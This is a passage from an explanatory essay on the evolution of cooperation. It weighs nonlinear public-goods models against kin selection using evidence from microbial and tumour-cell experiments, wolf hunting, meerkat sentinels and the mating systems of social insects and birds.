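As with the *Salmonella* strains, whether this is cooperation without assortment depends on what counts as an individual. Suppose three randomly drawn bacteria start each group and multiply equally into thousands. The founders are unrelated on average, and all the descendants of each founder can be treated as one player in a three-player game. But any two cells from the group have about a one-in-three chance of descending from the same founder, so the cells are related. Both descriptions predict the same growth, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

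The 2010 paper also used these strains to examine Hamilton's rule. Because the benefit curve was S-shaped, the effect of adding a producer differed between mixtures, so no fixed cost and benefit fit all of them. As in the earlier dispute over synergy terms, this counts against the version of the rule with fixed values but not against the regression version, whose values may change with the population.

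In 2010, Jeff Smith, David Van Dyken and Peter Zee addressed the same problem in an experiment on *Myxococcus xanthus*, the bacterium in Khan's example. They mixed a cooperative and a cheating strain in different proportions and measured how well starving cells of each strain formed spores. The effects were far from additive and made cooperation unusually resistant to cheats.

Archetti and colleagues present this as coexistence without assortment. Smith, Van Dyken and Zee, however, found that selection depended on population structure, and on more than average relatedness. When effects are strongly nonlinear, selection also depends on how often cells are in groups made up almost entirely of their own type, which can differ between populations with the same relatedness. Their result is good evidence for nonlinear benefits, but it doesn't show that cooperators need no assortment.

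A study by Felix Becker and colleagues (2018) also fits the list imperfectly. They worked with *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium that releases pyoverdine, a molecule that collects scarce iron and makes it available to cells. They measured the cost and benefit of pyoverdine, then grew populations that started with different proportions of producers. The proportion of producers across all the populations rose at first, because populations with more producers began growing sooner.

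But the title of their paper calls this increase transient. Once pyoverdine became plentiful, more of it brought little further benefit. These diminishing returns ended the productive groups' lead over the others, and with it the producers' advantage. Producers could keep gaining only if something re-formed the groups before the advantage disappeared. Cremer's doctoral thesis models this situation, with growing populations in which cooperation rises temporarily and individuals are regularly assigned to new groups.

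Three other bacterial examples say little about cooperation between strangers:

- In a 2018 study of *Bacillus subtilis* by Adam Rosenthal and colleagues, fewer than 15 per cent of the cells were enough to remove toxic acetate from their surroundings. Cells switched this activity on and off at random, so producers and non-producers could be genetically identical.
- In a 2010 study of *E. coli* by Henry Lee and colleagues, a few antibiotic-resistant cells released indole, which helped the other cells survive the drug. The resistant cells' own mutations also protected them, so they had a private reason to persist.
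- Matishalin Patel and colleagues (2019) analysed the toxins with which *Bacillus thuringiensis* pierces an insect's gut. Once there is enough toxin to break through, more brings no benefit, so they treated the situation as a volunteer's dilemma. Their work is a mathematical model, not an experiment, and it predicts that selection depends on both the number of bacteria an insect swallows and their relatedness.

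### When experimenters change relatedness

In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling also used pyoverdine in an experiment that manipulated relatedness directly. They grew two strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a relative of *P. putida* that can infect people, one that makes pyoverdine and one that doesn't. They started each group either from one clone, which made relatedness high, or from two, which made it lower. They also varied the scale of competition. In one treatment, more productive groups supplied more of the cells for the next round, while in the other, every group supplied the same number.

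Producers did best when relatedness was high and productive groups could supply more cells. A group's extra growth can't help cooperators if every group supplies the same number of cells.

This is strong evidence that relatedness can determine how a public good fares, because the experimenters varied relatedness while using the same strains. But they didn't vary the shape of the benefit curve, so the experiment can't show whether a different curve would have made relatedness unnecessary. In yeast, Gore and colleagues showed that a mixture can persist without relatives, but their result leaves open how much relatives contribute to invertase production outside the laboratory.

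An experiment that varied both relatedness and the shape of the benefit would be more informative. It could regroup the same strains at random or by clone, and do so under conditions that made the benefit either nearly linear or strongly curved. For yeast, changing the starting concentration of sugar might alter the curvature.

### Tumour cells that share a growth factor

The most deliberate test of the nonlinear model used cancer cells. In *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics in neuroendocrine pancreatic cancer*, Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015) studied insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II), which stimulates cell growth and protects cells from dying. They took one line of pancreatic tumour cells from mice that make IGF-II and another from mice without the gene for it. The producers carried a fluorescent marker so that a machine could count the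 two types.

They first established that IGF-II behaves as a costly public good:

- Without added IGF-II, non-producers grew more slowly than producers.
- Adding IGF-II made non-producers grow faster along an S-shaped curve but hardly affected producers.
- With plenty of it, non-producers grew faster than producers, which indicates that production has a cost.
- Non-producers also grew better in liquid in which producers had been living, but not in liquid from other non-producers.

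They then mixed the two types in various proportions and varied the amount of serum, a blood product that supplies nutrients and growth factors. With more serum, cells depend less on the IGF-II that producers make, so its benefit falls relative to the burden of making it. In 10 per cent serum, the usual concentration for these cells, producers declined rapidly. At low concentrations, they increased. At intermediate concentrations, the two types coexisted, though producers could die out if they started at a low frequency.

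These cultures thus had both a stable mixture and an invasion barrier, like the boat example and the yeast that Sanchez and Gore studied. Changes in frequency over five days fitted the same pattern, as producers declined when they were very rare or very common. As serum increased, the barrier rose and the stable frequency of producers fell, until no mixture could persist. Mixed cultures also grew fastest at intermediate frequencies of producers, as the model predicted.

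The design does not rule out other explanations. The two lines came from different mice, so they may have differed in more than IGF-II production. Serum contains many substances, so changing its concentration could affect cells in several ways. The experimenters partly addressed this by adding IGF-II itself, which had a similar effect to adding serum. They noted that the added IGF-II could also work by reducing the number of producers the cells needed, without changing the cost-benefit ratio.

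The experiment doesn't rule out assortment, either. The experimenters mixed the cells when they put them in the dish, but the cells then grew in a layer, where daughter cells can stay close together. The longer they grow undisturbed, the more often a producer's neighbours will be its relatives. To address this, Archetti and colleagues simulated irregular networks that resemble a layer of cells. Producers and non-producers coexisted there too, and how often the simulated cells were remixed made little difference. Comparing often-remixed cultures with undisturbed ones in the laboratory would have been stronger evidence.

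If their interpretation is correct, a drug that removes growth factors from a tumour would slow its growth at first but also increase the number of producers the tumour needs. The population could then move to a new equilibrium with more producers, which might explain why some patients relapse.

### How many cells share the growth factor?

Gerlee and Altrock (2015) responded in a published letter, *Complexity and stability in growing cancer cell populations*. They accepted the central finding that the growth of both types depended on the frequency of producers, and noted that there had been little direct evidence of this in cancer before. In a blog post with the same title, Gerlee (2015) praised the experimental work but had doubts about the theory. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori published a reply.

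In *Eco-evolutionary public goods shared among neighbors*, Altrock later described what the two critics had found missing from the original model. It dealt with payoffs, not with the births and deaths of cells in a growing population, and it reproduced the general pattern without being fitted to the measured growth rates. Archetti then shared the original data so that the critics could try the fitting themselves.

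The critics published their own model in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* (Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues, 2019). It lets the number of cells change and again gives producers an S-shaped benefit. For cultures in 5 per cent serum, it has a barrier at about 23.5 per cent producers and a stable mixture at about 78.4 per cent, which happen to be close to the boat's 20 and 80 per cent. At higher serum concentrations, the mixture disappears. The model thus supports the original explanation.

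However, nobody had measured how many neighbouring cells share the IGF-II that a producer releases, so Kimmel and colleagues assumed values from 4 to 40. Their equilibria depend on this number, and the range is wide enough to change whether producers persist. If half the cells in a neighbourhood had to contribute to a threshold good, producers could persist at a cost-benefit ratio of up to 0.44 in random groups of 4, but only up to 0.13 in groups of 40. In the model, enlarging the neighbourhood brings the barrier and the stable mixture closer together until both vanish.

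Kimmel and colleagues call a small neighbourhood a form of assortment in itself, because a producer is always one of the producers in its own neighbourhood. A small neighbourhood isn't assortment in the sense used for the boat, which concerns only an individual's partners. The experiment can't be evidence for either definition, but a reader comparing the two papers could easily mistake the difference in wording for a disagreement about the cells.

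*Share, but unequally* explains the same data with a rival model, and concludes that a stable mixture requires producers and non-producers to receive unequal amounts of the growth factor. This resembles the private share in yeast. A producer might gain from its own IGF-II because only a few cells share it, or because the producer captures some before the rest diffuses away. The growth curves alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require measuring how IGF-II concentration falls with distance from a producing cell.

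Later work also shows that tumour cells can affect one another without playing this kind of game. Noble, Walther and colleagues (2021), in *Paracrine behaviors arbitrate parasite-like interactions between tumor subclones*, grew two lines of mouse breast cancer cells together. One line grew faster than it did alone, and the other grew more slowly. They traced this to substances that the cells released, and concluded that the winning line was in effect farming the losing one. A change in growth rate when two cell types are mixed therefore doesn't establish that they share a public good. Researchers must also find out which cells make the substance, how much making it reduces their fitness and which cells benefit, as they did in the experiments with invertase and IGF-II.

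## Evidence from animal societies

Field biologists can often see which members of a group contribute, and they can compare species whose groups differ in relatedness, but they can't regroup wild animals at random in every generation, as experimenters do with microbes. Much of the evidence for nonlinear benefits in animals comes from observing hunting and guarding, while much of the evidence for kin selection comes from comparing species that help raise others' young.

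### Wolves hunting elk

In *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012) analysed 469 encounters between wolves and elk in Yellowstone National Park. They could recognise 94 of the wolves, mainly from five packs. They divided each hunt into three tasks, attacking, selecting one elk and killing it, and recorded which wolves took part in each.

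Each additional wolf raised the odds of completing a task by about 45 per cent until the group reached three or four wolves, and larger groups did no better. The evidence for this pattern is weakest for killing, where a model in which group size had no effect fitted almost as well.

Success seems to have levelled off because individual wolves did less, not because poor hunters got in the way. It levelled off whatever the group's ability, and large groups took no longer to complete a task. Beyond four hunters, each wolf became less likely to make the kill as the group grew, and participation fell fastest for killing, the most dangerous task. Breeders, which had pups to feed, held back less than non-breeders. The wolves did not seem to be taking turns, because one that had performed a task earlier in the day was more likely to perform it again.

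Archetti and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rates and put it into their model of random groups. The outcome depends on the relative cost, meaning the cost to each hunter as a share of the full benefit:

- Above about 0.2, hunters disappear.
- Between about 0.08 and 0.2, there is an invasion barrier with a stable mixture of hunters and free-riders beyond it.
- Below about 0.08, the barrier vanishes, because even a lone hunter gains more than it loses.

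Nobody has measured the cost of hunting to wolves, and Archetti and colleagues used a hypothetical value of 0.15 in the example they drew. MacNulty and colleagues inferred that hunting is costly partly from the fact that wolves held back most from the dangerous task. Their inference therefore can't also be used to test whether the cost is low enough for hunters to persist but high enough for some wolves to free-ride.

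The benefit curve is uncertain too. The model needs hunting success for each number of contributors, but the field data give it for each number of wolves in the hunting group, which *Differential wolf pack size persistence and the role of risk* describes as those "at least superficially participating". If four wolves in a group of eight hold back, the group may do no better than a group of four, even if eight determined hunters would do much better. MacNulty and colleagues conclude that success levels off because of free-riding, so the plateau doesn't show how much a fifth active hunter would add. Similarly, *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?* reports that African wild dog packs grow only if they have at least four members, which suggests a threshold in pack size but doesn't show how many dogs must contribute.

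Wolf packs are families, in which most non-breeders are grown offspring of the breeding pair. A wolf that helps kill an elk feeds its parents and siblings as well as itself. The model of random groups shows that hunting could persist among unrelated wolves for some fitness costs of hunting, but real packs don't form at random.

### Harder prey

The same five packs also hunted bison, which are larger and more aggressive than elk. In *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014) found that success in capturing bison levelled off at 9 to 13 wolves, compared with 2 to 6 for elk. Lone wolves captured about 14 per cent of the individual elk they attacked and 1 per cent of the individual bison.

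On these figures, the second, third and fourth wolves each add roughly 5 to 8 percentage points to the chance of capturing an elk. For bison, each extra wolf raises the odds of capture by 40 per cent up to a group of 11, so the second wolf adds about 0.4 percentage points and the eleventh about 5. The chance of capturing a bison therefore rises slowly at first, then more steeply, and then levels off.

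MacNulty and colleagues attribute the difference to greater cooperation against difficult prey. This agrees with De Jaegher's result that a high threshold can favour cooperation, which De Jaegher also applies to predators facing larger prey. The packs were families whichever animal they hunted, so the difference also suggests that participation depends on what an extra hunter can achieve. However, the bison study measured group success rather than individual effort, so it doesn't show directly that fewer wolves held back. It also doesn't count against kin selection, because helping depends on its benefit under Hamilton's rule too.

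### Do guards protect themselves?

In many bird and mammal species, one animal watches for predators from a raised position while the rest of the group feeds. One sentinel may be enough to warn everyone, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Early explanations relied on kin selection or reciprocity, but an animal that has eaten enough may simply be safest on guard when no other animal is watching.

In 1999 Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues reported evidence for this in meerkats, a species of mongoose. Meerkats guarded from safe sites, and solitary animals also spent part of their time on guard, although they had no group to protect. The animals followed no regular rota, and when the researchers fed them, they guarded more and returned to guarding sooner.

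Guarding has a lower cost for a well-fed animal, because it loses less by not foraging. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten players, halving the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b from 0.32 to 0.16 raises the equilibrium frequency of volunteers from 12 to 18 per cent. Meerkats can do better than players who choose independently, because they can see whether another animal is already on guard. However, if the guard's own safety outweighs its lost feeding time whatever the others do, there is no social dilemma to explain.

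Later work suggests that guards act partly to protect others. The University of Cambridge's *Research suggests meerkat predator-scanning behaviour is altruistic* describes how Peter Santema and colleagues observed non-breeding helpers just before and just after pups joined the group's foraging trips. The helpers suddenly became more watchful once the pups were present. This doesn't establish altruism in Hamilton's sense, which requires that helping reduce the helper's lifetime reproductive success.

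Guarding is risky in some species. Ridley, Nelson-Flower and Thompson (2013), in *Is sentinel behaviour safe?*, found that predators of pied babblers, which are cooperatively breeding birds, targeted sentinels more often than foragers. Sentinels were also further from cover and took longer to reach it after an alarm. Early warning could still leave a sentinel better off than if nobody had kept watch, so the risk alone doesn't rule out a direct benefit.

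*Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups* (Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues, 2026) models vigilance as a public good with diminishing returns. Each animal's payoff is b(S) − c(v), where b(S) is its benefit from the group's total vigilance, S, and c(v) is what it loses through its own vigilance, v. If each extra bit of vigilance brings a larger loss than the last, as in an open field, all members keep some watch. If an animal loses a lot by going to a lookout but little by watching from it, one or a few animals do all the guarding. Both patterns arise even when each animal serves only its own interests, so the presence of sentinels isn't evidence of kin selection.

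This result assumes that animals adjust to one another. Pilgrim and colleagues find that if vigilance is instead a fixed inherited trait, free-riders can always invade a population of sentinels. The invasion need not eliminate the sentinels, since in the volunteer's dilemma defectors invade but then coexist with volunteers.

### Mating systems and the origin of helpers

Kin selection instead predicts which species should evolve helpers. If a mother mates with M males who father equal shares of her young, the average relatedness between siblings is 1/4 + 1/(4M). An animal's relatedness to its own offspring is 1/2. A helper must therefore add more siblings to make up for each offspring it gives up when its mother mates with more males.

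| Mother's mates | Average relatedness to siblings | Extra siblings needed per offspring given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | More than 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.31 | More than 1.6 |
| Very many | 0.25 | More than 2 |

These averages also hold for bees, wasps and ants if helpers raise equal numbers of sisters and brothers. A female in these insects has a relatedness of 3/4 to her full sisters but only 1/4 to her brothers.

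Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested kin selection in eusocial insects, whose workers help rear siblings instead of their own offspring. They mapped the mating habits of 267 species of bees, wasps and ants onto an evolutionary tree. In all eight independent origins of eusociality for which they had data, the ancestral females most probably mated with one male. Females with more than two effective mates occurred only in lineages whose workers could no longer mate or become full breeders.

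This counts against the view of the biologist E. O. Wilson (no relation to David Sloan Wilson) that high relatedness resulted from eusociality rather than causing it. But Hughes and colleagues couldn't tell whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved with it. In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, E. O. Wilson objects that the data leave out many lineages that never became eusocial. This is a serious limitation because if solitary species also usually mate once, single mating at the origin of eusociality would be unsurprising. The finding about workers that can't become breeders doesn't depend on that comparison, although E. O. Wilson held that multiple mating also had other explanations.

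Simulations also challenge the view that monogamy favors cooperation by raising relatedness. In *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs, 2011), multiple mating lowered relatedness but made it more likely that at least one offspring would become a helper, and helping often spread faster as a result. Davies and Gardner (2018) defend the role of monogamy in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*.

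Birds show a similar pattern. Cornwallis, West and colleagues compared 267 bird species in *Promiscuity and the evolutionary transition to complex societies* (2010). The biologist Jerry Coyne reports in his blog post *Sex versus sociality* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) that about 12 per cent of broods in cooperatively breeding species included young from outside matings, against 24 per cent in other species. The ancestors of species that became cooperative also appeared to have been less promiscuous than those of species that did not. Coyne considers this fairly strong support for kin selection but warns that inferring ancestors' behaviour from living species is uncertain.

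*Evolution of female promiscuity in Passerides songbirds* found no association between promiscuity and cooperative breeding, though it describes its test as probably weak because it recorded cooperative breeding only as present or absent. *Extra‐pair paternity in birds* reports that the highest known rates of extra-pair paternity are in cooperative breeders, such as Australian magpies (81 per cent of offspring) and superb fairy-wrens (72 per cent). Low promiscuity may have helped cooperative breeding to start, but these species continue to breed cooperatively without it.

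How groups form also affects whether their members specialise. Downing, Griffin and Cornwallis, in *Group formation and the evolutionary pathway to complex sociality in birds*, reconstructed the history of cooperative breeding across 4,730 species. Where grown offspring stayed with their parents, distinct breeders and helpers evolved. Groups of unrelated adults stayed smaller, and their members didn't specialise.

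Roberta Fisher, Charlie Cornwallis and Stuart West found a similar pattern among cells in 2013. They compared multicellular species whose cells all descend from one cell with species whose groups may include unrelated cells. The clonal species had more types of cell, and were more likely to have sterile cells and to be unable to live as single cells.

These comparisons are evidence that relatedness matters for specialised and sterile helpers. However, none of them measured benefit curves or tested whether unrelated animals could sustain group hunting or lookout duty.

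### A worker that never reproduces

Archetti and colleagues accept that kin selection is needed to explain sterile workers. A sterile worker has no offspring whatever the benefit curve, so a gene for becoming one can spread only through relatives that carry it and reproduce. The benefit curve still matters because it determines how many relatives a worker adds. Suppose a nest needs three helpers to raise four extra young, and two are already helping. A third could instead raise three offspring of her own, which count as 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 when weighted by relatedness. The four extra young count as 4 × 1/2 = 2 if they are her full siblings, 4 × 1/4 = 1 if they are half-siblings, and 0 if they are unrelated to her. Her contribution is pivotal in all three cases, but selection favours helping only when the young are full siblings.

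*Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (Boomsma, 2009) finds that permanently sterile castes arose only in families whose parents stayed monogamous for life. Offspring in these families are on average as related to their siblings as they would be to their own young, so even a slight advantage in raising siblings favours helping.

In some social bees and wasps, workers can still mate and take over as breeders. Unrelated ant queens sometimes found a nest together, and each can gain directly because she may lay eggs there. A public good with a threshold or diminishing returns could sustain cooperation in such groups.

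### Measurements that could separate the accounts

The first step is to measure relatedness between group members, relative to the population in which their offspring compete. *The Genetic Relatedness in Groups of Joint-Nesting Taiwan Yuhinas* reports that average relatedness between members of the same breeding group was only 0.069 for males and 0.016 for females. At such low values, kin selection is unlikely to explain helping unless it reduces the helper's own reproduction very little or greatly benefits the recipient. High relatedness, as in wolves, shows only that kin selection could operate.

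Biologists also need to know how much one more contributor adds. Removing an animal doesn't isolate this, because it leaves both fewer contributors and fewer animals to share the food. A better test would compare groups of the same size with different numbers of active members. For the Yellowstone wolves, this means plotting success against the number that attack rather than the number present.

The effect of contributing on an animal's reproduction has to be measured over its lifetime. Helpers and birds that share a nest usually produce fewer young per year than birds that breed alone, but *Lifetime reproductive benefits of cooperative polygamy vary for males and females*, a study of acorn woodpeckers, explains that they may make up for this by surviving longer or breeding more successfully later. Counting only one season's young could therefore make mutual benefit look like altruism. If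 contributors still have fewer offspring over their lifetimes than they would have had without contributing, a nonlinear benefit isn't enough to explain why they contribute.

Finally, biologists can test whether the rarer type, cooperator or defector, does better. Individual wolves and meerkats can switch between the two, so the test for them is whether an animal does better by contributing when few others do and by holding back when many do. If so, the benefit is nonlinear, but this wouldn't exclude kin selection, because benefits can also be nonlinear among relatives. Groups of unrelated breeders, such as the yuhinas, would therefore provide a clearer test than wolf packs.
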